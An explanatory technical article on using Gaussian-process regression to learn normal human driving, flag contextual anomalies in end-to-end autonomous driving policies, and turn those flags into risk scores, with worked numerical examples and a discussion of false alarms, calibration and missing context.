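# Gaussian-process anomaly detection and risk scoring for end-to-end autonomous driving policies

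## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and what counts as an anomaly in its behaviour?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into a driving plan, or directly into steering, throttle and braking commands. ("Policy" is the robotics term for any rule that turns observations into actions.) Engineers train the network as a single system from examples, so there is no written rule that says what the car will do at a junction it has never met. Crash counts take a long time to show how safe a policy is, because serious crashes are rare. One proposal uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an expected value together with an uncertainty, to learn from safe human driving what a driver normally does in given conditions. It then flags the moments when the policy does something else as anomalies, and combines their number and size into a risk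 score.

The proposal relies heavily on the term "anomaly". A car can behave oddly while remaining perfectly safe, or drive dangerously in a way that looks normal. How much oddness and danger can differ depends partly on how the policy learned to drive.

### Inputs, outputs and the older alternative

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser definition that includes any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, even if the network is trained in stages. Camera images are the most natural input. Many designs add lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), the car's current speed, and a route command such as "turn left" from a navigation system. Most of the networks in the survey output a steering angle and a speed for the next instant. Others output waypoints, the positions the car should pass through over the coming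 seconds, and a conventional controller operates the wheel and pedals. EMMA, a research model that Vanhoucke presents in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, takes images, a route command and a text description of the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints.

The choice of output matters when comparing the policy with human drivers. The same steering-wheel angle produces different turns in different cars, so a record of normal steering angles from one car model doesn't apply to another. Curvature (one divided by the turning radius) and waypoints can be compared across cars.

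The older design is a pipeline of separate modules that detect objects, locate the car, plan a path and carry it out. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, ran about thirty modules in six layers. When such a car misbehaves, engineers can usually trace the fault to a module, for instance a missed detection. However, each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. In a residential street a driver should slow down, since a child may run after it. On a motorway hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be safer. The modular team has to add "ball" to the list of detectable objects, assign it a different penalty in each setting, and then keep doing the same for other rare cases. An end-to-end network can in principle learn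 such distinctions from data, including clues nobody would have listed, like the headlights of a hidden car reflecting off other objects. But because it has few intermediate outputs to inspect, its behaviour is hard to explain afterwards.

### Learning from human driving

The dominant training method in the survey is imitation learning. People drive, and the car records pairs of an observation oᵢ and the human's action aᵢ. Training then adjusts the network π to make its average error on the N recorded pairs as small as possible:

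(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the gap between the network's action and the human's, for example the absolute difference in steering angle. ALVINN, the first network of this type, learned to follow lanes on public roads, and Nvidia later revived the approach with a much larger network that steered a commercial vehicle. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and collects rewards for good ones, mostly in simulation. Some teams imitate first and reinforce afterwards.

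A network's average score over recorded driving mostly reflects easy, common driving. Most of the recording shows a car going straight at a steady speed, so a network can score well even if it gets the rare, hard parts wrong. Another problem is what researchers call the inertia problem. The car's current speed is an excellent predictor of its speed a moment later, and a network that relies on this tends to stay still after stopping at a traffic light.

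The best-known weakness appears only when the network drives the car, because its own outputs then change what it sees next, while its training data came from human driving. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) down the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and the network points it one degree off the direction of the road. The car now moves sideways at 20 × sin 1°, about 0.35 metres per second. If it is 1.9 metres wide, it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side and reaches the line in a little over two seconds. The human drivers stayed near the centre, so the network has seen few or no images from this position and angle paired with the right steering correction. Its next command is closer to a guess. If the guess is bad, the car drifts further and the view becomes even less like the training data.

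In a crude worst-case model, the policy errs with probability ε at each decision while the view is familiar, and never recovers after its first error. On recorded data, where every view comes from a human's driving, the policy makes εT errors on average over T decisions. When the policy is in control, an error at decision t makes the remaining T − t decisions bad as well, so the expected number of bad decisions is roughly εT²/2 if εT is small. At ten decisions a second for one minute (T = 600) and an error chance of 1 in 10,000, that means 0.06 errors on the recording and 18 bad decisions on the road. Real policies recover from many errors, so 18 is a worst case under this model's assumptions rather than a forecast.

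The remedies all add examples of recovery to the training data. Nvidia's engineers shifted and rotated camera images as if the car had strayed, and paired each one with a command to steer back. Other teams injected noise into the steering while a human drove, so that the human had to correct it. In DAgger, the model drives and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches. Shifted images have been enough for lane-keeping, but for driving in general, the survey points out that expert time is expensive and there are unlimited ways to go wrong.

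### What is on the road in 2026

Companies disagree about how much of the driving to leave to a single network, and Tesla leaves most of it. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the company began releasing version 15 of FSD (Supervised) in November, with upgrades, in Tesla's words, to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". The driver must still watch the road at all times. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate", but it hasn't defined a critical intervention or given the baseline, so the number can't be compared with anything. Tesla also runs a separate driverless service. *让人类交出方向盘*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September, and that Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas by the 22nd.

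Wayve, a London company, also builds end-to-end systems, but they work with a range of sensors, while Tesla's cars rely on cameras. Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides on Uber's London network from 3 September. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system into a van in Japan. Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that the system is the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into" (TimesLIVE, *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers*, 2026).

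Waymo, which carries paying passengers without a driver, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Its own system is a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into identified objects, a slower vision-language model that reasons about the whole scene, and validation of the output while the car drives. The company also keeps hand-written rules and detailed maps. At a Japanese industry summit in September, Nvidia presented Alpamayo 2 Super, a reasoning model with 34 billion parameters that engineers shrink to about 2 billion for use in a car. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on the event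 in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, describes a conventional stack running alongside the model. Each proposes a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks one.

Siddartha Khastgir, who works on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other". The hybrids are harder for an outside observer to interpret, though, because the car's motion may result from the network's choice, a rule's veto or the arbiter's selection, and an odd manoeuvre doesn't show which.

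### Three kinds of anomaly

Statisticians commonly sort anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones. Applied to a car's actions:

- A **point anomaly** is a single value that is rare whatever the circumstances. Braking at 9 metres per second squared, near the limit of the tyres on a dry road, is rare in any kind of driving.
- A **contextual anomaly** is a value that would be normal elsewhere but is unusual in its present context. Driving at 30 km/h is ordinary in a residential street and very unusual in the free-flowing middle lane of a motorway.
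- A **collective anomaly** is a group of values, each unremarkable, that are unusual together. A small steering correction to the left means nothing, but forty of them in a minute, alternating with forty to the right, mean that the car is weaving.

The Gaussian-process method learns an expected action for each context, so it mainly detects contextual anomalies. Which actions it flags depends on the variables used to describe the context. If these are only speed, road curvature and the gap to the car ahead, the method cannot distinguish braking for a ball from braking for no reason.

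Most research on anomalies in autonomous driving concerns oddities in the scene rather than in the policy's behaviour. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) ranks these by how hard they are to detect, from single pixels through unknown objects to whole scenarios that unfold over time. In that paper, a contextual anomaly is a familiar object in an unusual place, such as a person on a billboard, and a collective anomaly is a familiar object in unusual numbers. The doctoral dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) separates external anomalies, which occur in the environment and are improbable given the training data, from internal ones, which originate in the system and lead to erroneous outputs. A pedestrian whom the network fails to detect because it has never seen their costume is both external and internal. An ordinary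 pedestrian whom the network can't classify as standing or moving is only an internal anomaly.

### Unusual, wrong and harmful

An unusual scene, an unusual action, a wrong action and a crash can each occur without the other three, so none of them implies another.

| Case | Unusual scene | Unusual action | Wrong action | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trailer ahead carries a whole tree, and the car follows at its normal distance | Yes | No | No | No |
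| On an empty, dry street with a 50 km/h limit, the car drives at 35 | No | Yes | No | No |
| The car rolls through a stop sign at walking pace, as many local drivers do, with nobody near | No | No | Yes | No |
| The car waits at a red light and another driver runs into the back of it | No | No | No | Yes |

Data on what drivers do is enough to judge whether an action is unusual, but judging whether it is wrong requires a standard from outside the data, such as a traffic rule or a judgement that a safer option was available. Whether an action leads to a crash also depends on luck and on other people. Rolling stops are hard for any method that learns normality from human driving, because if the recorded drivers made them habitually, the model will learn them as normal and not flag them. A slow car on an empty street causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. Tampuu and colleagues make the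 related point that reinforcement learning may produce policies that drive safely but not much like people.

Real incidents mix the categories. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports a driver's account of a Tesla on FSD version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. By that account, the action was plainly wrong but didn't cause a crash. Continuing along a clear road is normally ordinary behaviour, and only the crossing signals made it an anomaly here. A monitor whose context omits those signals would have no reason to flag it.

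Some evidence suggests that failures occur in situations that look ordinary. Bogdoll trained two models on the same task by different methods and looked for disagreements between them, which exposed systematic failures "most often in seemingly normal situations". This counts against assuming that a familiar scene is safe. However, the task was a perception problem, telling moving from static objects in lidar data, so the result doesn't show that driving decisions fail in the same pattern.

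### Watching the policy and judging the watcher

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs while the vehicle drives and can raise an alarm. Some monitors check the policy's actions, while others check whether the scene is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term more broadly, and distinguishes inputs outside the conditions a system was built for from inputs outside what its model has learned. A car built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign has left its operational design domain, the set of conditions its maker intended it for, so the maker has promised nothing about how it will handle the sign. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside that domain, so the maker is responsible for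 how the car handles it, even though the model has not properly learned it.

An open-loop test replays recorded drives and compares the policy's decisions with the human driver's. It is cheap and safe, but the policy's actions have no effect on the recording, so the drift described earlier cannot develop. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a real road, the policy's actions change what it sees next. Tampuu and colleagues cite an experiment with 45 driving models that measured how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results. Mean squared error on recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 with the rate of successful trips, while three better measures, including mean absolute error, had correlations above 0.6. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, which is about 15% for 0.39 and 36% for 0.6. The same doubt applies to a monitor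 that has been run only on recordings. It may correctly flag each departure from the human driver, but the recordings can't show what the departure would have led to.

A monitor has two error rates at a given alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless moments at which it raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of bad moments at which it doesn't. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds, and equals the probability that the monitor gives a random bad moment a higher score than a random harmless one. Suppose two bad moments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad moment has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scoring moments at random would give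 an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare bad moments are. If 10 out of 10,000 moments are bad, a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. At ten checks a second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces around 360 false alarms in an hour of harmless driving, though fewer separate episodes, since neighbouring checks tend to agree.

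All three measures also depend on what the tester chose to label "bad". A monitor may reach an AUROC of 0.95 at distinguishing unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones and still detect wrong actions no better than chance.

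## How does a Gaussian process learn expected driving and flag deviations?

To flag a contextual anomaly, a monitor needs an expected action for every context and a limit on how far the policy may depart from it. The simplest way to get both is a table. *Detection of Anomalies in Traffic Flows with Large Amounts of Missing Data* (He, Harrison and Huang, 2023) addresses a contest problem that used vehicle counts from 400 road sensors in California. The contest organisers grouped the counts by sensor, weekday and hour, computed each group's mean and standard deviation, and called a count anomalous if it lay three or more standard deviations from its group's mean.

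A Gaussian process (GP) can learn expected steering from records of safe driving. It uses each record to predict at nearby inputs as well, and its margin of error widens where records are sparse. A table would instead divide variables such as road curvature, speed and the gap ahead into bands, and average what safe drivers did in each cell. Six variables with five bands each make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and everyday driving fills only a small part of them. He et al. had a similar shortage of data, since contestants received only 1 to 10% of each sensor's records, and they filled the gaps with GP regression.

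### A distribution over functions

For driving, the input x is the context and the output y is the action that a safe driver took in it, such as a steering angle. The model is

y = f(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Here f is the unknown typical safe action in each context, and ε is the scatter around it, with mean zero and variance σ². The scatter includes measurement error and differences in how careful drivers steer.

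Ordinary regression assumes a formula for f, such as a straight line, and fits its coefficients. GP regression assigns probabilities to whole functions, as Rasmussen and Williams explain in the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). The technical definition is that the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A joint Gaussian needs only means and covariances, so a GP needs a mean for each input and a covariance for each pair of inputs. Engineers often subtract the overall average from the outputs and set the prior mean to zero. The covariances come from the kernel, and a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

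k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance τ² sets how far f typically lies from its mean. The length scale ℓ sets how similar two contexts must be for one to be informative about the other. The values of f at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale apart and 0.01 when they are three apart. With a length scale of 20 km/h for speed, f at 50 km/h is strongly correlated with f at 55 km/h and almost uncorrelated with f at 110 km/h. Each context variable can have its own length scale.

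The squared-exponential kernel assumes a very smooth f, which suits a gentle bend better than sudden braking. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions. The choice of kernel family may matter little. When Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) swapped kernels in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, their average anomaly score changed by at most 0.07, though the benchmark datasets were unrelated to driving.

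### From recorded drives to an alarm

Suppose there are N recorded pairs. Let **y** be the list of recorded actions, K the N × N table of kernel values between recorded contexts, and **k** the list of kernel values between a new context x* and each recorded one. Conditioning the Gaussian on the records gives a posterior mean and variance for f at x*:

m(x*) = **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**

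where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded actions. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as records accumulate near x*. It covers only the uncertainty about f, and a single new action also scatters around f, so the predictive variance is v(x*) + σ². (Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to N³, so long driving logs need approximations.)

When the policy takes action a in context x*, the monitor computes the standardised residual

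z = (a − m(x*)) / √(v(x*) + σ²)

and raises an alarm if |z| exceeds a threshold, commonly 3.

That leaves the settings τ², ℓ and σ². The usual method is to choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the recorded actions after averaging over all functions f:

log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y** − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term is poor when the recorded actions are surprising under the chosen settings. The second penalises settings loose enough to make almost any record plausible.

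### A worked example with two records

In this example, road curvature, in arbitrary units, is the only context, and steering, in degrees, is the action. The prior mean is 0, the signal variance 4, the length scale 1 and the noise variance 0.25. The data contain two records from safe drivers: 0 degrees at curvature 0, and 2 degrees at curvature 1. The kernel value between them is 4e^(−0.5) = 2.43, so K + σ²I has 4.25 on its diagonal and 2.43 off it.

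The policy now steers 4 degrees at curvature 0.5. The kernel value between 0.5 and each record is 4e^(−0.125) = 3.53, and the formula gives each record a weight of 0.529. The expected steering is 0.529 × 0 + 0.529 × 2 = 1.06 degrees. The records reduce the prior variance from 4 to 0.27. Adding the noise variance gives 0.52, so the standard deviation is 0.72 degrees. The monitor raises an alarm because z = (4 − 1.06) / 0.72 = 4.1.

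Later the policy steers the same 4 degrees at curvature 3, a far sharper bend than any on record.

| | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steering | 1.06° | 0.36° |
| Predictive standard deviation | 0.72° | 2.04° |
| z for steering of 4° | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Alarm at a threshold of 3 | Yes | No |

The expected value at curvature 3 makes no physical sense, because a sharper bend needs more steering. If steering rose in proportion to curvature, as the two records suggest, the correct steering angle would be about 6 degrees. Far from its data, however, a GP's prediction returns to the prior mean, which is zero here. Steering in the direction of the bend would trigger an alarm only above 6.5 degrees, so a car that turned far too little would not be flagged. A better prior mean, such as a straight line through the records, would help, but only to the extent that the line is accurate.

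Two records are also too few to determine the settings. With the variances held constant, the log marginal likelihood is −3.79 at a length scale of 1 and −6.06 at a length scale of 10, so the data are about ten times less probable at the longer scale. But at a length scale of 0.1 it is −3.76, slightly higher than at 1. The records are evidence against a nearly flat function, but they don't show whether the function is smooth or fluctuates rapidly between the two points.

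A single bad record does more damage than a doubtful length scale. Suppose one of the supposedly safe drivers had also steered 4 degrees at curvature 0.5, and nobody removed the record. The expected steering there rises to 2.58 degrees, the standard deviation falls to 0.62, and z for the policy's 4 degrees drops from 4.1 to 2.3, so the alarm disappears. In *Anomaly Detection in Vessel Track Data*, a thesis on ship movements, Smith (2013) found that all the detection methods he reviewed require a model of normality free of anomalies. Somebody therefore has to decide which human drives count as safe before the GP is fitted.

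### Unfamiliar contexts need their own alarm

The monitor raises no alarm at curvature 3 because z divides the deviation by the predictive standard deviation, which is large there. This division helps avoid flagging the policy on little evidence, but it also makes the monitor least sensitive where there are the fewest records, which may well be where the policy has had the least training too. In this example, no steering angle below about 6.2 degrees can raise an alarm in a completely unfamiliar context. A low z there means only that the GP's prediction is too uncertain to judge the action against.

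The variance therefore needs an alarm of its own. Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, propose a convenient scale for it. Their knowledge score is the fraction of the prior variance that the data have removed:

G(x*) = (prior variance − posterior variance) / prior variance = **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k** / τ²

The last form holds for kernels like the one above, whose prior variance is the same everywhere. For GP regression, G is always between 0 and 1. In the example, it is 0.93 at curvature 0.5 and 0.02 at curvature 3. It doesn't depend on the units of the output, so the same threshold can work for both steering in degrees and braking in metres per second squared. It also doesn't use the policy's action, so the monitor can compute it before the policy acts.

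Butler and colleagues' monitor checks G before the residual. If G is below a threshold ρ, the monitor reports "unknown"; otherwise it checks the residual. They tested this on artificial data, with 50 training points at inputs between 0 and 1 and 1,000 test points, many of them outside that range. The detector separated normal points from anomalies considerably better once they discarded test points with low G. They show the gain as curves and give no AUROC values. Part of the gain is automatic, because discarding the hardest cases makes any detector look better on the rest. A car can't discard a bend it is already in, so "unknown" has to lead to some action, such as slowing down or alerting a driver. They leave open how to choose ρ.

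Bindini and colleagues' method attaches an interval to each anomaly score. When they set aside the 5% of test points with the widest intervals, AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on a dataset of concrete strength and from 0.92 to 0.95 on one of toxicity to fish. Setting aside the 5% with the most unusual contexts instead, as judged by a separate outlier detector, improved AUROC on none of the five datasets. This is decent evidence that the GP's own uncertainty is worth using, though it comes from small tables of laboratory and engineering data rather than traffic data.

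The knowledge score's reliability depends on the kernel, whose length scale is an assumption about how far each record's influence extends. In the worked example, increasing the length scale from 1 to 3 would raise G at curvature 3 from 0.02 to 0.65, even with the same two records. A length scale that is too long can therefore keep the alarm from triggering in unfamiliar contexts.

### How many false alarms to expect

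A GP's residuals are calibrated if z follows a standard normal distribution on safe driving outside its training data. About 32% of the values should then lie outside ±1, 4.6% outside ±2 and 0.27% outside ±3. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, a perfectly calibrated monitor with a threshold of 3 flags about 0.0027 × 36,000 = 97 frames in an hour of faultless driving. Adding a second GP for acceleration, with the same threshold, would bring the total to as many as 194. The two GPs would still miss unusual combinations of steering and acceleration when each is normal on its own. Detecting those requires a GP with several linked outputs.

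Raising the threshold reduces the number of flagged frames, but by how much depends on the far tails of the residual distribution, where real data are scarce and the Gaussian assumption is weakest. If the residuals are exactly Gaussian, a threshold of about 4.2 brings the expected number down to one frame an hour. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, looks much like a Gaussian in the middle but has heavier tails. If the residuals follow that distribution, a threshold of 4.2 flags about 105 frames an hour, and a threshold of 3 flags about 420.

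To deal with the problem of tails in his work on ships, Smith combines the GP's forecast with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to judge whether a movement is too extreme to belong to normal traffic. A more direct remedy is to run the monitor on recorded safe drives that were not used to train the GP, and set the threshold to give a tolerable number of alarms. Conformal methods can attach a formal guarantee to such thresholds. The test drives should be whole trips by drivers who are not in the training set. If engineers instead split the recordings frame by frame at random, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set from a tenth of a second away, and the monitor will look better than it is.

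Four features of real driving can cause an overall threshold to give the right number of alarms but in the wrong places.

### Noise that varies with context

Once the kernel settings are fixed, v(x*) depends on the recorded contexts but not on the recorded actions. It is therefore just as large where drivers all do the same thing as where they disagree, provided the contexts are equally dense in both places. The noise variance σ² is constant, so it doesn't reflect the difference either.

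Suppose safe steering has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees on motorways and 2 degrees in car parks, with half the recordings from each. The best-fitting single noise level is √((0.25 + 4)/2), or about 1.46 degrees, so an alarm limit of three standard deviations is 4.4 degrees. This limit flags 2.9% of normal frames in the car park, or about 1,000 an hour, but misses a 4-degree steering error on the motorway, which is eight times the standard deviation there.

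Real drivers vary in this way. *When Context Is Not Enough* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) modelled how drivers follow the car ahead in HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In one example, the fitted spread of acceleration grew after a driver finished braking and had open road again. In another, where the driver often switched between accelerating and braking, the spread stayed small.

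The remedy is to let the noise depend on the context. Bindini and colleagues use two GPs, one for the typical value f₁ and one for the logarithm of the standard deviation f₂, and define a normalcy score:

NS(x, y) = (y − f₁(x)) / exp(f₂(x))

Because both functions are uncertain, the score has a distribution, and the method reports its mean with a 95% interval. Unlike z, the score has only the scatter between drivers in its denominator, so a lack of data widens the interval instead of shrinking the score. In the worked example, with the noise standard deviation known to be 0.5, steering 4 degrees at curvature 0.5 scores 5.9, with an interval from 3.9 to 7.9. The same steering angle at curvature 3 scores 7.3, with an interval from about −0.5 to 15. The second interval shows an engineer that the action may be extremely odd or entirely normal, whereas z = 1.8 makes it look normal.

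The benefit of the second GP depends on the data. Bindini and colleagues planted artificial anomalies in five public datasets by shifting values by 10 to 50% of their range. The second GP raised AUROC by at most 0.03 over a GP with constant noise. On a dataset of yacht resistance, though, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when false alarms outnumber real anomalies, from 0.57 to 0.88. The simplest baseline, a straight-line fit with a single standard deviation, came within 0.03 of the full method's AUROC on four of the five datasets. Anyone proposing a GP monitor for driving should report that baseline too. If a linear fit does as well, the GP's main remaining advantage is that it shows where it lacks data.

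### Two good ways round an obstacle

Suppose a van is parked in the middle of a wide street. Half the safe drivers steer 5 degrees left and half steer 5 degrees right, each with a scatter of 0.5 degrees. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions has a mean of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of about 5 degrees. Passing the van on either side then gives |z| of about 1, while driving straight into it gives |z| = 0, the lowest possible anomaly score.

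More data won't fix this, since the average of two good manoeuvres really is a crash. The model has to represent the two options separately, for example with a mixture:

p(a | x) = w₁ N(a; m₁(x), s₁²) + w₂ N(a; m₂(x), s₂²)

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of drivers who choose each side. The alarm rule changes as well. The monitor flags actions with a low probability density instead of a large distance from the mean, and driving straight on, ten standard deviations from either group, is then extremely improbable. Zhang, He and colleagues note that traffic researchers already use mixtures to represent types of driver, and hidden Markov models to represent switches between accelerating, cruising and braking. The manoeuvre can also become part of the context. If the policy outputs a planned path, the monitor can read off which side it has chosen and compare its steering only with drivers who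 chose the same side. A policy that outputs steering alone gives no such clue until it has begun to turn.

Mixtures add the difficulty of choosing how many components to use. With too few, a crash between two manoeuvres can look normal again. With too many, the model can fit a separate component to one careless driver's habits and classify them as normal.

### Frames that resemble their neighbours

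The GP described so far treats the scatter ε as independent from one frame to the next, but a driver who is braking slightly harder than expected now will almost certainly still be doing so a fifth of a second later. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023) fitted a standard formula for how drivers accelerate behind another car to HighD data. They modelled each residual as a multiple of the one 0.2 seconds earlier plus fresh noise, and estimated the multiple at 0.989. With longer histories, they found positive correlation for up to 5 seconds and negative correlation between 5 and 10 seconds, so a driver who has accelerated more than expected tends afterwards to accelerate less than expected.

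Correlation doesn't change the expected number of flagged frames if each frame is calibrated on its own, but the 97 expected per hour arrive in clumps, so one hour may have none and the next several hundred. Correlation does more harm to the fit. If a driver takes a bend a little wide for ten seconds, the GP treats the resulting hundred frames as independent observations, although their residuals are all similar. Its posterior variance shrinks too far, and the knowledge score for that bend approaches 1 after a single pass by one driver. Under the simple model with a multiple of 0.989, the 18,000 frames in an hour at five a second carry about as much information on the average residual as 100 independent ones. The negative correlation at longer gaps makes the true figure higher, but it remains far below 18,000.

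One remedy is to add a correlated term to the model, so that the action is f(x) + δ(t) + ε, where δ(t) is a second GP whose input is time. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) took this approach and concluded that about five seconds of past actions help to predict the next. Zhang, He and colleagues let the strength and duration of the correlation change with the context. They tested the model by simulating ten seconds of car-following from many starting points. With a neural network for the average behaviour, the error in acceleration was 0.215 metres per second squared, against 0.709 when they treated frames as independent. A fixed squared-exponential kernel for time achieved 0.218, so almost all the improvement came from modelling the correlation rather than from adapting it to the context, the benefit that Zhang, He and colleagues stress. The independent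 version was overconfident when drivers changed behaviour and too cautious in steady traffic, so a monitor built on it would tend to raise false alarms at transitions and miss faults during the steady periods.

Zhang, Wang and Sun instead predict each residual from earlier ones and test only what is left over. On their data, this cut the noise standard deviation from 0.240 to 0.019 metres per second squared, which makes a monitor extremely sensitive to sudden changes but nearly unable to detect slow ones. Suppose a policy's excess acceleration grows evenly to 1 metre per second squared over ten seconds. Each 0.2-second step adds 0.02, and the leftover never exceeds 0.031, or 1.6 standard deviations. But the ordinary residual reaches 1/0.240, or about 4.2, standard deviations and raises an alarm. A monitor should therefore test both the leftover, to detect sudden changes, and the ordinary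 residual, to detect persistent deviations.

### Context that the model leaves out

Some of the correlation between frames exists because the model lacks an input. Zhang and Sun point out that car-following models generally ignore the brake lights of the car in front. A human driver sees the lights and eases off early, and a model whose only inputs are speed, gap and closing speed leaves that second or two of deceleration unexplained. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) attributes unexplained variability to unobserved driver factors, measurement noise and mismatch between model and reality.

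A monitor that lacks a variable may flag a correct response to it and pass a policy that ignores it, as with the ball in the residential street. In the safe drives, the variable's effect appears as extra noise, which raises σ² and makes the monitor less sensitive everywhere. Neither the predictive variance nor the knowledge score reveals that the variable is missing. An ordinary street at an ordinary speed has thousands of similar records, so G is close to 1 with or without a ball in the street.

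One remedy is to add the missing variable to the GP's inputs. To find candidates, engineers can check whether residuals from safe drives stay on one side of zero for seconds at a time, then watch the video of those stretches for a common cause. But with more variables, the GP needs many more records to be equally certain, because contexts that were close in three dimensions may be far apart in ten. Variables such as brake lights and balls also require a perception system to detect them, and the kernels above can't usefully compare raw camera images. Adding such variables one at a time also brings back the hand-made lists that end-to-end driving was meant to avoid.

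## How are flagged anomalies turned into a risk score?

A Gaussian-process monitor produces a long list of flagged frames, many of them false alarms. Insurers and regulators need a shorter summary of how often a policy departs from safe driving and by how much, so a risk score condenses the list into a number. The score's designer has to make several choices, some of which can reverse the ranking of two policies.

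### From insurance telematics to driving networks

Researchers at the University of Limerick developed the idea for insurers, who set prices from past claims but had hardly any for automated cars. Design World's *Study Assesses Risk In A Changing Insurance Market For Driverless Vehicles* (2017) describes an early version by Cian Ryan, who argued that faults in a complex automated system will probably show up in its steering, braking and acceleration. Unusual driving may therefore be a symptom of faulty hardware or software.

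*Semiautonomous Vehicle Risk Analysis* (2019) applied a multivariate Gaussian to accelerometer and GPS data from manually driven cars, and measured risk by the relative frequency and severity of the anomalies. A multivariate Gaussian describes all the sensor readings together as one bell-shaped cloud. In the standard version of the method, the distance d of a reading **x** from the centre of the cloud is given by

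d² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ C⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

where **μ** lists the average readings and C holds their variances and covariances. Suppose that speed and the strength of cornering have a correlation of −0.5, because people corner gently on fast roads. A reading two standard deviations above average on both is unremarkable on either one alone. Its distance is 4, however, and only about one reading in 3,000 lies that far out if the data really are Gaussian.

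The 2019 paper also inferred parameters for cars with semi-autonomous features, to work out how risk is divided between the driver and the system as control passes between them. The recorded driving was manual, so the system's share of the risk was inferred without observing automated driving.

Ryan, Murphy and Mullins (2021) then studied full automation in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving Risk Analysis*. They simulated an end-to-end policy with a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images, and compared its behaviour with safe human driving. They used a GP to detect contextual anomalies and calculated the risk score from the anomalies' frequency and severity. A GP can account for context such as speed more flexibly than a multivariate Gaussian because it can learn curved relationships between variables. A multivariate Gaussian can include speed, but the expected value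 of any other variable then changes linearly with speed, with constant scatter.

The abstracts of the two papers don't give the amount of data, the full feature list, the alarm thresholds, the score formula or any numerical results. The score described below is therefore a general one, not a reconstruction of theirs.

### Are a policy's oddities symptoms of faults?

Ryan and colleagues treat a network's driving anomalies as symptoms of technology errors. They draw an analogy with human drivers, whose abnormal driving is caused by weaknesses, such as fatigue or aggression, that a network doesn't have.

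The analogy is reasonable but imperfect, because anomalies and faults can each occur without the other. Braking for a ball that the GP's context omits produces an anomaly without any fault. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian may hold a steady speed, which is normal on a clear road and so may not be flagged. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) raises the same objection to anomaly-based risk measures in general.

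Fatigued human driving doesn't always look abnormal. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (Lee, Badescu and Lin, 2026) used a public dataset of six people who drove their own cars on two routes near Madrid while acting out normal, aggressive or drowsy driving. On one driver's motorway trips, the forward accelerations clustered more tightly around zero when he acted drowsy than when he drove normally. Most of the drowsy trip therefore looked calmer, and a few extreme readings set it apart from the normal one.

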